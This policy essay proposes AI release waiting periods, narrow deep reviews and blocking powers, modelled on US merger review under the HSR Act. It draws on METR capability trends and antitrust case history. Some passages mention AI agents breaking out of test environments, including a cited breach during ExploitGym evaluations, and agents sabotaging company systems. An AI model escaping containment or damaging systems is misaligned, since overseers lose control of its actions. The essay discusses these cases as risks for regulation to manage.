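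A penalty of this size would be too small to deter an AI developer. A developer that skipped a 30-day wait would owe at most about $1.6 million. If its new model earned, say, $1 million a day, launching early would bring in $30 million. An AI law would need a penalty tied to revenue, or the power to make the developer give up what it earned by launching early.

### What standing still would mean for a model

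During an HSR waiting period, the merged company does not yet exist, but a finished AI model is already on the developer's computers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to copy it. A waiting period can keep the model from customers, but it cannot remove these internal risks.

Some of those risks come from AI agents, models set up to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent may write and run code, search internal files or start experiments. The table separates the activities a standstill could cover.

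| Activity during the wait | Harm it could cause before the wait ends | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Contained testing by staff | Misuse by the testers, or an agent breaking out of the test environment | Allow |
| Ordinary internal work | Misuse by a much larger group of staff, faulty or sabotaged code, and damage by agents with access to company systems | Forbid for a short period, then allow |
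| Access for selected outside testers | Misuse by a tester, or by someone who steals a tester's login | Allow for testers named in the filing |
| Paid access to a hosted model | Misuse by customers, though the developer can switch off access | Forbid until the main wait ends |
| Publication of the weights | Misuse by anyone, with no way to recall the copies | Forbid for longest |

Theft is possible in every row, and a standstill may prolong that exposure by keeping a valuable model in storage for additional weeks. The developer's security measures therefore have to be in place before the waiting period starts.

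Contained testing can cause harm too. A forum post (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) links to OpenAI's brief report on a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during evaluations called ExploitGym. The exception for contained testing should therefore require the developer to describe the test environment and report any breakout immediately.

Internal work is the hardest activity to decide about, because both its value and its risks appear to be growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. According to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably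 explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If METR is broadly right, a standstill that covered only outside release would leave the developer free to use the model for perhaps its most consequential work, building the next model. A long ban on internal work would be a heavy burden for the same reason. A ban of about two weeks would give the regulator time to read what the developer plans to let its agents do and to ask for limits, such as human approval before an agent changes security settings.

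Outside testers could work under rules like those for a clean team. The filing would name them, and they could look for dangers but not use the model in their own business. The developer would keep a record of their sessions. During the wait, the developer could advertise the launch, negotiate contracts and prepare its servers, as merging companies can plan their integration. Giving a customer access would be gun-jumping, even if the developer called it a test.

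### A release calendar

How long a waiting period delays a developer depends mostly on when the developer files. If it has *R* days of other work left when it files and the wait lasts *W* days, the delay is *W* minus *R*, or zero if *R* is larger. For example, a 30-day wait doesn't delay a developer that has 30 days of other work left.

Suppose a developer finalizes a hosted model on Monday 1 March 2027. Tests for serious dangers, whose results must be in the filing, take until 16 March. Testing the safeguards, working with outside testers and preparing the servers take until 15 April, when the model would be ready for customers. The table compares filing on 16 March with filing only once everything is finished. It also includes a faster developer that completes its danger tests on 8 March and all its other work on 22 March. Deadlines that fall on a weekend move to Monday, as they do under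 the HSR Act, and each developer launches on the day its wait ends.

| Filing date | Launch with no rule | Launch with a 14-day wait | Launch with a 30-day wait | Launch with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March, with 30 days of work left | 15 April | 15 April (no delay) | 15 April (no delay) | 14 June (60 days late) |
| 15 April, with no work left | 15 April | 29 April (14 days late) | 17 May (32 days late) | 14 July (90 days late) |
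| 8 March, with 14 days of work left | 22 March | 22 March (no delay) | 7 April (16 days late) | 7 June (77 days late) |

A 14-day wait delays only a developer that files late. A 30-day wait also delays a fast developer, and a 90-day wait delays every developer by at least two months. A developer may be fast because it is efficient or because it tests too little, and the rule would treat both cases the same. When a developer tests too little, the added time is useful only if someone uses it for testing.

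Early filing works only if the version stays fixed. Testing often reveals something the developer needs to correct, and if each correction restarted the waiting period, the wait would no longer overlap with the remaining work. Withdrawing and refiling would also cause a delay. If the developer that filed on 16 March withdrew on 15 April and refiled on Monday 19 April, a second 30-day wait would end on 19 May, 34 days after the planned launch.

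### The waits against the pace of AI

A thirty-day wait matters more in a field that changes quickly. METR measures progress by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long human experts take, and most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days).

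On that trend, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete grows by about 9% in 14 days, 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90 days. The longest horizon METR found for public models in November 2026 was about 27 hours. If the best models could complete 27-hour tasks when a developer filed, the best models 90 days later would complete tasks of about 48 hours.

The model under review does not improve while it waits, but its competitors might. If every developer waits 90 days, each model reaches the public 90 days later and the gaps between releases stay the same, so the delay does not accumulate. It could accumulate if the standstill also covered internal work for 90 days, because the developer's researchers would get each model late and might start its successor late. A developer outside the rule, such as one in another country, would gain up to four fifths of a doubling on those inside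 it.

The 3.6-month figure depends on one organisation's tasks, though the method has held up fairly well. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% margin either way, a 90-day wait would be between 75% and 91% of one doubling time. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also could not rule out that the people who timed the harder tasks were more skilled than those who timed the easier ones, which would bias the trend.

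*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal multiples of task length represent equal gains in ability. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was more regular above 30 minutes. Since current models work on tasks of many hours, the problem affects comparisons with older models more than the arithmetic here.

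A bigger doubt is whether METR's trend applies outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) argues that the trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real company work. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times the time horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those estimates implied. If ordinary work is the better guide, a 30-day wait sets developers and their customers back less than it would if METR's trend held. For some dangers, however, test results may be the better guide. Breaking into a computer network has a clear measure of success, like many of METR's tasks, and an attacker can fail often and still succeed.

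Policymakers have to weigh this pace against the time a good review takes. METR's staff spent months studying Anthropic, using internal data that a short filing would not include. That study covered the company's whole research process, so checking one model should take less time. But 30 days is still best seen as time to read a filing and decide whether to begin a deep review. Extending the wait to 90 days for every model would delay many harmless releases without guaranteeing that anyone examined them.

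One filing could instead start three waiting periods. Ordinary internal work could begin after 14 days, paid access to a hosted model after 30 and publication of the weights after 90. The developer that filed on 16 March could use its model internally from 30 March, sell access from 15 April and publish the weights on 14 June. Publication would have the longest wait because it can't be reversed, and by then the regulator would have seen two months of customer use. The main objection is that some developers compete by publishing weights and sell little or no access, so they would in effect face a 90-day wait.

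### Updates and urgent fixes

Updates too small to require a new filing should involve no wait. The developer could report them to the regulator in a monthly log. The filing for a major update could start a wait of only 14 days if the regulator had recently examined the previous version, since reviewers would only have to study the changes.

Urgent security fixes need a different kind of exemption. If users discover a way around the safeguard that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks, making the developer wait even two weeks to repair it would prolong the danger the rule exists to prevent. The developer should be able to install the fix immediately and notify the regulator within two days. It should also be free at any time to restrict access, switch the model off or return to a version that has already completed the waiting period.

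A developer might misuse the exemption by including an upgrade in the same release as a repair. The law could limit urgent fixes to changes that add or restore a safeguard, close a security hole or reduce access, and exclude any that give the model new tools or make it publicly available for the first time. Even an honest repair may alter behaviour the developer did not intend to change if it involves further training, so the developer should repeat the main danger tests within 14 days and send the regulator the results. If the model had become markedly more capable, the developer would have to either return to the earlier version and repair the safeguard another way, or restrict access while it made a full filing.

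If repairing a flaw on day 25 of the initial wait restarted a 30-day clock, the developer would lose 25 days and might leave the flaw alone until after the launch. For a repair that meets the conditions for an urgent fix, the developer should update and recertify its filing, as merging companies do when they refile, but keep the original deadline. A repair that requires extensive retraining could add a fixed period, perhaps seven days.

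When a developer has published a model's weights, a fix reaches only the people who choose to download it, and everyone else can keep using the flawed version. Delaying a safer replacement would therefore protect nobody, so the developer should be able to publish it at once if the repair is the only change.

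## The second request

A 30-day wait gives a regulator time to read a filing, but not to investigate a worrying one. When a merger needs closer review, the antitrust agency extends the waiting period by issuing a second request.

### From filing to full investigation

Only one of the two antitrust agencies investigates a deal. If both want a case, their staffs negotiate, and it normally goes to the agency with more experience of the industry or the companies. The companies have no say, and the 30-day waiting period keeps running while the agencies negotiate. Some disputes have lasted until the final day, according to Collins's lecture slides, *Unit 6. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (2026). Attempts to assign each industry to one agency failed because neither the agencies nor the congressional committees that oversee them would give up jurisdiction.

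The investigating staff usually call the companies 7 to 10 days after the filing, when up to a third of the waiting period has passed. They ask for business plans, three years of market research and the names of the 10 to 20 largest customers, and they invite the companies to explain why the deal is harmless. Answering is voluntary, but it is the companies' best chance of avoiding a second request.

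The staff spend most of the remaining time telephoning customers and competitors. They give customers' views great weight because customers would pay any higher prices. They discount complaints from competitors, who would often gain from a price rise and may be complaining because they fear a more efficient rival.

By day 30 the agency must let the deal proceed, persuade the buyer to withdraw and refile, or issue a second request. Collins lists several findings that can each be enough for a request, including incriminating company documents, serious customer complaints, a market with four or fewer competitors left, and a merger between unusually close rivals.

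No judge approves the request. The decision typically falls to a deputy assistant attorney general at the Justice Department and to the chairman or a commissioner at the FTC. Outsiders therefore have little way to check a decision not to investigate. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* (2026) describes allegations of political interference in the $1.6 billion merger of Compass and Anywhere, two large real estate brokerages. The Wall Street Journal reported that Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, wanted an in-depth investigation and that Compass appealed to officials above her. The department cleared the deal without a second request.

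### What counts as an answer

An agency can send each company only one second request, and must do so before the initial wait ends. Collins describes the result: "If you can only ask once, ask for everything." In a case involving several products, a request often covers the files of 60 to 120 employees. The agency asks for sales data, pricing documents, research plans and records of bids won and lost, with English translations of anything in another language. It often also questions three to five employees of each company under oath, for six to eight hours each. Companies typically need 8 to 30 weeks to comply, and some need much longer.

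After a second request, the final 30-day wait ordinarily begins only when both companies have "substantially complied". A company may ignore the request, since it is not a subpoena, but it cannot close its deal if it never answers.

The HSR Act does not define substantial compliance. In September 1976 Rodino told the House that "lengthy delays and extended searches should consequently be rare". He thought a company could leave out marginally relevant material, or data that would take a long time to compile, and still comply. He said Congress had dropped the proposed automatic injunction because delays of many months might kill most mergers. The agencies have at times taken a much stricter view and accepted only insignificant gaps in a company's response.

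Companies' lawyers have a third reading, in which a company starts the final wait by submitting what it has and explaining what is missing. An agency that disagrees must then ask a court to extend the wait. No court has settled the question.

Blockbuster came closer to a ruling than any other company. In 2005, it was racing another bidder to buy the video rental chain Hollywood Video when the FTC asked a court to find Blockbuster's response inadequate. Blockbuster fought back, and the FTC quickly settled for a short extension that ended before Hollywood's shareholders were due to vote. Collins, Blockbuster's lead lawyer at the time, suspects the FTC was deliberately stalling. Disputes like this rarely reach court because both sides usually prefer to compromise.

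### Timing agreements

Morrison & Foerster (2026) point out that the final wait of 30 days, or 10 in a cash tender offer, is little time to review a production that may run to millions of documents. The agencies therefore ask for a timing agreement, a contract in which the companies promise not to close the deal until an agreed date. The agreement does not change the statutory waiting period. A company that broke it would breach the contract rather than the HSR Act, though Collins knows of no company that has broken one.

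The FTC's Bureau of Competition asks for 60 to 90 days after a company complies, and calls this "a benchmark and not an upper limit". It also asks for 30 days' notice before the company certifies that it has complied. The Justice Department's standard period was 60 days according to Jones Day (2019) and 90 days in the 2022 model according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* (2026). It is 60 days again in the department's *Model Timing Agreement* (2026). These periods include the statutory 30 days.

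Companies can refuse, but Jones Day warned that the agency may then be less willing to narrow its request or limit the number of depositions. Staff with only 30 days may also use that time to prepare a lawsuit instead of hearing the companies' arguments. Companies have some bargaining power too. According to Morrison & Foerster, negotiations had become so burdensome that many companies were complying without an agreement, leaving the agencies only the statutory 30 days.

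The Justice Department responded in July 2026 with an optional faster route, which *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* presented as a return to older practice. The companies first produce only the material most likely to settle the matter. They meet with the division's leaders within 21 days, and within another 14 days the division decides whether to close the investigation, narrow it or require full compliance. The 35 days start only when that first production is complete, and the process sets no deadline for agreeing on what the companies must produce.

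In return, the companies accept the 60-day period, agree not to close during a lawsuit until the trial court has ruled, and give up the right to sue first. WilmerHale's *A Faster Track to Merger Clearance?* (2026) welcomes the clearer process but warns that a failed attempt could lengthen the whole review. Collins expects few companies to sign, because they could no longer take a dispute over substantial compliance to court.

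The table follows a typical deal, using Collins's estimates.

| Stage | Usual length | What determines the length |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to filing | About two weeks | The companies' preparation |
| Initial wait | 30 days | The statute |
| Answering the second request | 8 to 30 weeks | How much the agency asks for and how fast the companies work |
| Final wait | 30 days | The statute |
| Extra time under a timing agreement | One to three months | Negotiation |

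The statute fixes only about two months of a process that Collins puts at 5 to 13.5 months in all.

### How often, how long and at what cost

The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* shows that from fiscal year 2016 to 2025, the agencies issued second requests in 509 of the 21,496 transactions where they had the power to do so, or 2.4%. The annual share ranged from 1.6% to 3.0%. In fiscal year 2025, the agencies issued second requests in 41 transactions, or 2.1%, and opened at least an initial investigation in 9.7%.

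Large deals are much more likely to receive a second request. In fiscal year 2025, four of the 19 transactions above $10 billion received one (21%), compared with four of the 542 below $300 million (0.7%).

The number of second requests also follows the number of deals only loosely. The agencies issued 48 in fiscal year 2020, when there were 1,580 eligible transactions, and 47 in 2022, when there were 3,029. The additional deals may have been less worrying, but the numbers would also look like this if the agencies could handle only about 50 big investigations a year.

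The outcomes of these investigations are harder to establish, because the agencies often drop one without announcing it. The law firm Dechert tracks "significant" investigations, meaning those that end in a settlement, a lawsuit, an official closing statement or an abandonment that the agency announces. The yearly counts that Collins reproduces total 234 investigations for 2016 to 2025. Of these, 139 ended in a settlement (59%), 59 in a lawsuit (25%), 28 in abandonment (12%) and 8 in a closing statement (3%).

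Dechert's count therefore omits more than half of the 509 second requests, though its calendar years do not match the agencies' fiscal years exactly. Most of the missing deals probably went ahead unchanged. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) uses companies' own disclosures to help fill this gap. Of the 16 investigations in its outcome data for the first half of 2026, 14 (87.5%) ended with the deal free to close, seven without conditions and seven with a required settlement. Akin's data also omit investigations that neither side disclosed.

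Significant investigations averaged 7.1 months in 2011 and 12.3 months in 2025. Collins attributes the increase first to greater caution over settlements under the first Trump administration, and then to broader second requests and a reluctance to settle at all under Biden. The average fell to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), but that covers only nine investigations. The median fell less, from 11.6 months to 10.8, and Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* notes that one of the 2025 investigations was exceptionally long. Akin, which includes cases that closed without a public announcement, found an average of 9.1 months. Dechert counts from the deal's announcement, so its figures include the time companies take to prepare their filings. It advises companies to allow about 10 months, plus another 6 to 12 if they want to be able to fight a lawsuit.

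The annual report doesn't give the cost of compliance, and the law firms' trackers measure only time. As a rough illustration, lawyers reading a million documents at 50 an hour would need 20,000 hours, which would cost $1.2 million at $60 an hour. Economists, depositions and senior lawyers would add to that, while software could reduce it. Delay can easily cost more. A nine-month delay from a second request would cost the companies $45 million if their merger was expected to save $60 million a year.

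### The objection to delay without a judge

Critics object that an agency can impose this delay without having to persuade a court. Congress refused in 1976 to let the agencies stop a merger automatically, yet a second request can hold one up for most of a year. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, cites the case of Verisk, a data company that had agreed to buy the software firm AccuLynx. The companies abandoned the deal in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the deadline in their contract. ACT, whose members have an interest in being easy to buy, regards this as proof that delay alone can kill a deal. But the companies had chosen that deadline themselves, and the outcome does not show whether the merger was harmless.

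Defenders of the system can reply that about 98% of reported deals never receive a second request. Companies that do receive one can force the agency to sue within 30 days by complying with the request and refusing a timing agreement.

Few deals are investigated this way, so the total burden is limited, but that does not help a company in the 2% that are, especially as many of these investigations end with no action. An investigation that ends this way may still have been reasonable to open, since an agency often cannot tell whether a deal is harmful until it has seen the evidence. The length of the process is much harder to defend. Rodino expected agencies to ask mostly for data the companies had already assembled, and the statute does not require a search of 120 employees' files.

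### Grounds for a deep review of an AI model

A review on the merger timetable would be far too slow for AI. If METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow almost sevenfold during a ten-month review. A deep review therefore has to be much narrower than a second request and start from a specific question.

The law should list the grounds for a second request in advance. The table shows four, each with the first thing the regulator should ask for and the kind of answer that should end the review.

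| Ground | Example | First demand | What would end the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability result | In a test, the model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon | Access to the model, with and without its safeguards | Safeguards that withstand skilled attempts to get round them |
| A missing or weak test | Nobody seriously tried to find out whether the model can break into a protected network | The missing test, with a full record of how the testers ran it | A result below the danger level |
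| An earlier incident | An agent escaped from a test environment | Records of the incident and of the changes made since | A repeat of the test without an escape |
| A contradiction in the filing | The report to senior managers describes a risk that the filing plays down | The evidence behind both accounts | An explanation that fits the evidence |

The first 30 days should include a stage when developers can voluntarily supply missing information, as merging companies can. A missing test might take a week, and a developer that runs it promptly could avoid a deep review. Customers help the staff who review mergers, but an AI regulator would have no equivalent group, because the likely victims of a biological attack or a network failure don't know they are at risk. The closest substitutes are outside testers and the developer's own safety staff. Complaints from rival developers deserve the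 same suspicion as complaints from a merging company's competitors, since a rival gains from every week a launch is delayed. The law should name one lead agency so that a dispute between agencies cannot use up the first waiting period.

One senior official should decide whether to open a deep review and give the reasons in writing. That official, or anyone above, should also give written reasons for overruling staff who recommended a review. Congress or an inspector could then examine the record, though it would not prevent the kind of interference alleged in the Compass case.

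### What the regulator could demand

Model access matters most because it lets reviewers check results themselves. They should work on the developer's computers so that no copy of the weights is stored elsewhere. They also need the full records of the developer's evaluations, including failed attempts. If a model failed to break into a network, a summary might omit that the testers gave it only ten minutes. Finally, reviewers need a technical description of the safeguards and permission to attack them.

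The final item is a written safety argument, often called a safety case, in which the developer explains step by step why the planned release is acceptably safe and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each step. For example, a developer might accept that its model can help design a pathogen but argue that a filter blocks such requests, that expert attackers failed to defeat the filter in 500 hours, and that the company will suspend any account that keeps trying. Reviewers can then test the weakest step instead of searching thousands of documents for a problem.

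*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a fuller version of this, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. While a model is in training, the regulator would set specific requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that each one is met. This is a form of licensing, but a notify-and-wait rule could use the same method without requiring a licence. If the regulator published standard tests for each ground, developers could run them before filing. The paper lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among the proposal's main difficulties. Both would be easier in a deep review because it is limited to the question that prompted it.

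### Limits on length and scope

The regulator should keep the second request to a list of at most two pages, chosen from items the law already names. The developer's safety argument could be limited to 50 pages, with test records attached. The regulator should require searches of employees' email only when it has evidence that the developer concealed something.

The review should end 60 days after the regulator issues the demand, whereas the final HSR waiting period starts only when the companies have complied. A fixed end date would remove most disputes over substantial compliance. To keep a developer from stalling until the review ends, the law could give it 14 days to respond and extend the review by one day for each day the response is late, up to 30 days. The regulator would have five working days to identify anything missing. It could ask follow-up questions until the review ends, so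 it would have no reason to ask for everything at the start.

After 21 days, the regulator would have to close the review, narrow it or explain why it needed the remaining time. This would copy the most useful part of the Justice Department's new model. The developer should get this response automatically, without giving up any legal rights.

Under the calendar used earlier, a developer that filed on 16 March 2027 could receive a demand as late as 15 April. The deep review would then end on 14 June, or on 14 July at the latest if the developer answered late. This would delay a hosted model by two to three months. For published weights, the ordinary 90-day wait would also end on 14 June, so a developer that answered on time would lose no extra time.

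A review with a fixed deadline is predictable but can still be long. Britain's merger authority has fixed deadlines, but it took from June 2024 to March 2025 to clear American Express Global Business Travel's purchase of a rival, CWT, according to ACT. Extensions could also bring timing agreements back. A regulator might hint that it would sue unless the developer volunteered for another two months. The law could allow one extension of up to 30 days, only at the developer's written request, and the regulator could publish the number of extensions each year. Some developers would still request an extension because they feared a lawsuit, but the public could see any pattern in the yearly numbers.

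The standstill should continue only for activities related to the regulator's concern. If the concern is misuse by customers, the developer's own engineers can keep using the model. If it is an agent with access to company systems, the regulator would have to issue its demand within the first 14 days, before ordinary internal work could begin.

A developer should be able to appeal on the grounds that no listed reason for a review exists or that a demand goes beyond the list. An official outside the review team could decide the appeal within five working days, and a court could hear any further appeal. The model would stay off the market in the meantime, because otherwise every developer would appeal. If the developer lost, the days it had withheld the disputed material would count as days late. Any attempt to block the release would be a separate step.

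### Choosing among very few filings

The antitrust agencies can limit their investigations to 2.4% of deals because most mergers plainly do no harm. At that rate, an AI regulator that received 20 filings a year would conduct about one deep review every two years. But every filing would concern a model near the limits of what AI can do, so the closest comparison is with mergers above $10 billion. About a fifth of those received a second request in 2025.

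Comparing a review's expected benefit with its cost is a better guide than any fixed share. Suppose a deep review costs the developer and its customers $100 million in delay, and has a 50% chance of preventing a $10 billion harm that the model would otherwise cause. The review is worthwhile if the chance of that harm without it is above 2%, since 2% of $10 billion is $200 million, and half of that is $100 million. For a $1 billion harm, the chance would have to be above 20%. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but the calculation shows why a regulator might review a model that is very probably safe. It also shows why reviews should be short, since halving the cost halves the probability needed to justify one.

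On this reasoning, a regulator with enough staff might open deep reviews for a quarter or even half of all filings in some years. It should need less evidence of danger to open one for a publication of weights than for a hosted release, because published weights can't be recalled. The first model to reach a new level of dangerous capability should normally get a deep review too, while later models of similar ability might need only a comparison with it. This would penalise the first developer to reach that level, which is another reason to publish the tests in advance.

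An AI regulator could also review one or two randomly selected filings a year. The antitrust agencies have decades of second requests to show them which warning signs matter, but an AI regulator would begin with almost none. If it reviewed only models that looked dangerous in their filings, it would never learn how often a reassuring filing was wrong. Developers would also have more reason to test properly and report what they found if they knew any filing might be selected.

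## What the regulator can do when the wait ends

A deep review may convince the regulator that a model is dangerous, but it cannot by itself keep the model off the market. Merger review has the same limit. The HSR Act only delays mergers, so an agency that still objects when the waiting period ends has to persuade a court to block the merger.

### Stopping a merger in court

The agency usually sues under section 7 of the Clayton Act. That section covers any merger that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the agency has to show a reasonable probability that the proposed merger will cause harm, but does not have to prove that prices will rise.

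The agency bears the burden of persuasion throughout, but judges divide the argument into steps set out in a 1990 appeals court decision, *United States v. Baker Hughes*. The agency usually begins by showing that the deal would give one company a large share of a concentrated market. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a 30% share was enough to presume harm. If companies with 20% and 15% of a market want to merge, the agency can rely on their combined 35% share. The companies must then produce evidence that this figure is misleading, for example because new competitors could easily enter. If they do, the agency has to win on the evidence as a whole.

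The first contest is usually over a preliminary injunction. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the FTC's burden rises as a case proceeds. The agency needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law in order to sue, but it needs a "proper showing" for a preliminary injunction and "proper proof" for a permanent one. Congress tried to save time at this stage. Under the U.S. Code (2017), when either antitrust agency asks for a preliminary injunction in a merger case, the chief judge of the district must immediately notify the chief judge of the regional appeals court, who assigns a judge to the whole case.

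The preliminary ruling often decides whether a deal goes ahead. Companies that lose it rarely wait for a trial, because financing and contracts have deadlines, and employees and customers may leave while the deal is in doubt. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve. The two were the only companies running clinical trials of a device to treat a dangerous heart valve condition. A judge issued a preliminary injunction after a hearing of several days, and the companies abandoned the deal.

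Most disputes end before a judge rules. The FTC and DOJ acted against 18 transactions in fiscal year 2025. They sued over five and settled five others. Companies abandoned four deals and restructured another four to meet the agencies' concerns. Of the five lawsuits, two later settled, one led to the JenaValve injunction, one was still awaiting trial when the agencies reported, and the FTC lost one. In the case the FTC lost, which concerned a maker of coatings for medical devices, the companies still sold part of a business after the FTC sued, and the agencies present that as a success.

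The mix of outcomes depends heavily on who runs the agencies. In the figures that Collins reproduces, 26 of 33 significant investigations ended in a settlement in 2016 (79%), but only three of 17 did in 2024 (18%), when companies abandoned nine deals. In the first half of 2026, seven of nine ended in a settlement. According to Mondaq's *HSR in Transition*, companies abandoned or restructured 81% of challenged deals in fiscal year 2024. Officials' willingness to accept a settlement changed over those years, while Section 7 stayed the same.

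Companies make these concessions because the agency can sue and might win. But some, like Verisk, abandon a deal only because a contract deadline arrives first.

### Clearance is not immunity

The agencies can still sue over a merger after the waiting period ends, because under the U.S. Code nothing they do or fail to do during the review bars a later case.

The best-known example is Instagram. The FTC let Facebook, now Meta, buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. At the end of 2020 it sued, arguing that Facebook had bought both to remove future rivals. It sued under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, rather than section 7 of the Clayton Act.

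In November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had defined a market for social networking among friends that left out TikTok and YouTube, but the judge found that both now competed directly with Meta's services. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. TikTok had reached the United States in 2018, six years after Meta bought Instagram.

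The timing also mattered legally, because the FTC sued under a provision that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The judge therefore required proof that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial. The FTC argued that a past violation could still be doing harm. The judge replied that allowing suits on that basis might be sensible, but Congress had not written the law that way. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce disputes the FTC's reading of the law.

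The judge never decided whether buying Instagram had harmed competition in 2012, so the ruling does not show that the original clearance was correct. Because the FTC did not rely on section 7, the case is also an imperfect guide to other late merger challenges. It still shows how delay can weaken an agency's right to sue, since the FTC kept that right but the market changed so much in the meantime that it became far less useful.

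### Acting after a model's release

An AI law should also preserve the regulator's power to act after the waiting period ends, because the period may expire without anyone having read the filing. For a hosted model, a court could order the developer to withdraw the model, restore a safeguard or close dangerous accounts. The developer could comply within hours, though any harm already done would remain.

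Once a model's weights are published, a court could do little more than fine the developer, make it pay for damage, or restrict its next release. These penalties might discourage other developers from taking the same risk.

An AI statute should explicitly cover violations that have ended. Otherwise, a developer could sell a dangerous model for two months, withdraw it the day before a lawsuit, and argue that the violation was over. A similar defence worked for Meta. Part of the FTC's complaint concerned restrictions on rival apps that Meta had lifted in 2018, and that part failed because the conduct had ended before the FTC sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*.

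Late cases would also weaken much faster than they do in mergers. The Meta case took five years from complaint to judgment. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double almost 17 times in that period. Long before judgment, the developer could argue truthfully that its model offered nothing people couldn't get elsewhere.

### A wait with nothing at the end

AI law still has no equivalent of section 7, so a regulator that finished its review could only write to the developer, publish a warning, or hint that government contracts were at risk. A developer worried about its reputation might cooperate, but it could refuse without breaking any law. If it gave in under pressure, it would have no standard on which to base an appeal.

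A legal test for an unacceptable model would have to specify how likely a harm must be. Suppose a release carries a 2% chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths, even though the attack will probably never happen. A law against models "likely" to cause a catastrophe would allow this release. A better test would set a maximum acceptable risk and require the regulator to prove that the model probably exceeds it, rather than that the harm will probably occur.

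The law would also have to specify what the regulator should compare the model with. Blocking a new model because it can explain a dangerous technique achieves little if existing models already explain it just as well. But if the regulator considers only the added risk, ten developers could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last without any single increase looking unacceptable. The law could avoid this by requiring the regulator to compare every model with what was available on a fixed date.

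Congress might, for example, prohibit a release that would create "an unreasonable added risk of mass casualties", given the developer's safeguards. That standard is vague, but so is section 7, which judges made workable with presumptions such as the one based on a 30% market share. An AI law could start with its own presumptions. If a model passed a published danger threshold in testing, the developer would have to produce evidence that its safeguards worked, and the regulator would keep the final burden of proof. But merger law had decades of cases to draw on, while someone would have to choose the AI thresholds before any court had seen a case.

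### Four powers to block a release

Congress could give the regulator any of four powers to enforce such a test. They differ mainly in who has to prove what.

| Power | What the regulator must show | What the developer must show | If nobody decides in time | When it becomes licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care enforced in court | To a judge, that the release would probably breach the duty | That its safeguards are adequate, once the regulator has made an initial case | The developer may release | If the model must stay off the market until the trial ends, however long that takes |
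| Emergency order | Specific evidence that a catastrophe could soon follow | Nothing at first | The order lapses | If officials can keep renewing the order without a judge |
| Administrative order with quick appeal | In written findings, that the release fails the legal test | On appeal, that the findings lack support or misread the law | The developer may release | If officials can block a model because the developer has not proved it safe |
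| Approval as a condition of release | A lawful reason for any refusal | That the model meets the safety standard | The model stays off the market | From the start |

The closest match to merger law is a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, with a judge deciding whether a planned release breaches it. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would combine such a duty with a government power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

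Reasonable care is an awkward standard for a release because it normally concerns conduct. A developer could test diligently and still end up with a model that nobody knows how to make safe. The duty should therefore cover the decision to release as well as the work that precedes it. The law could also keep the model off the market for three weeks after the regulator sued, to give a judge time to rule on a preliminary injunction. This pause would be much milder than the automatic injunction Congress rejected in 1976, because it would end on a fixed date whether or not the judge had ruled.

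An emergency order would be faster. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days, and an AI regulator could have a similar power for the same period. The requirement that harm be "imminent" would be hard to meet, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen harms nobody until a person uses it for that purpose, and the regulator will rarely know of a particular plot. The statute should therefore require evidence that harm could begin soon after release, but not proof that someone intends it. This power would also be useful after release, when users discover a way around a hosted model's safeguards.

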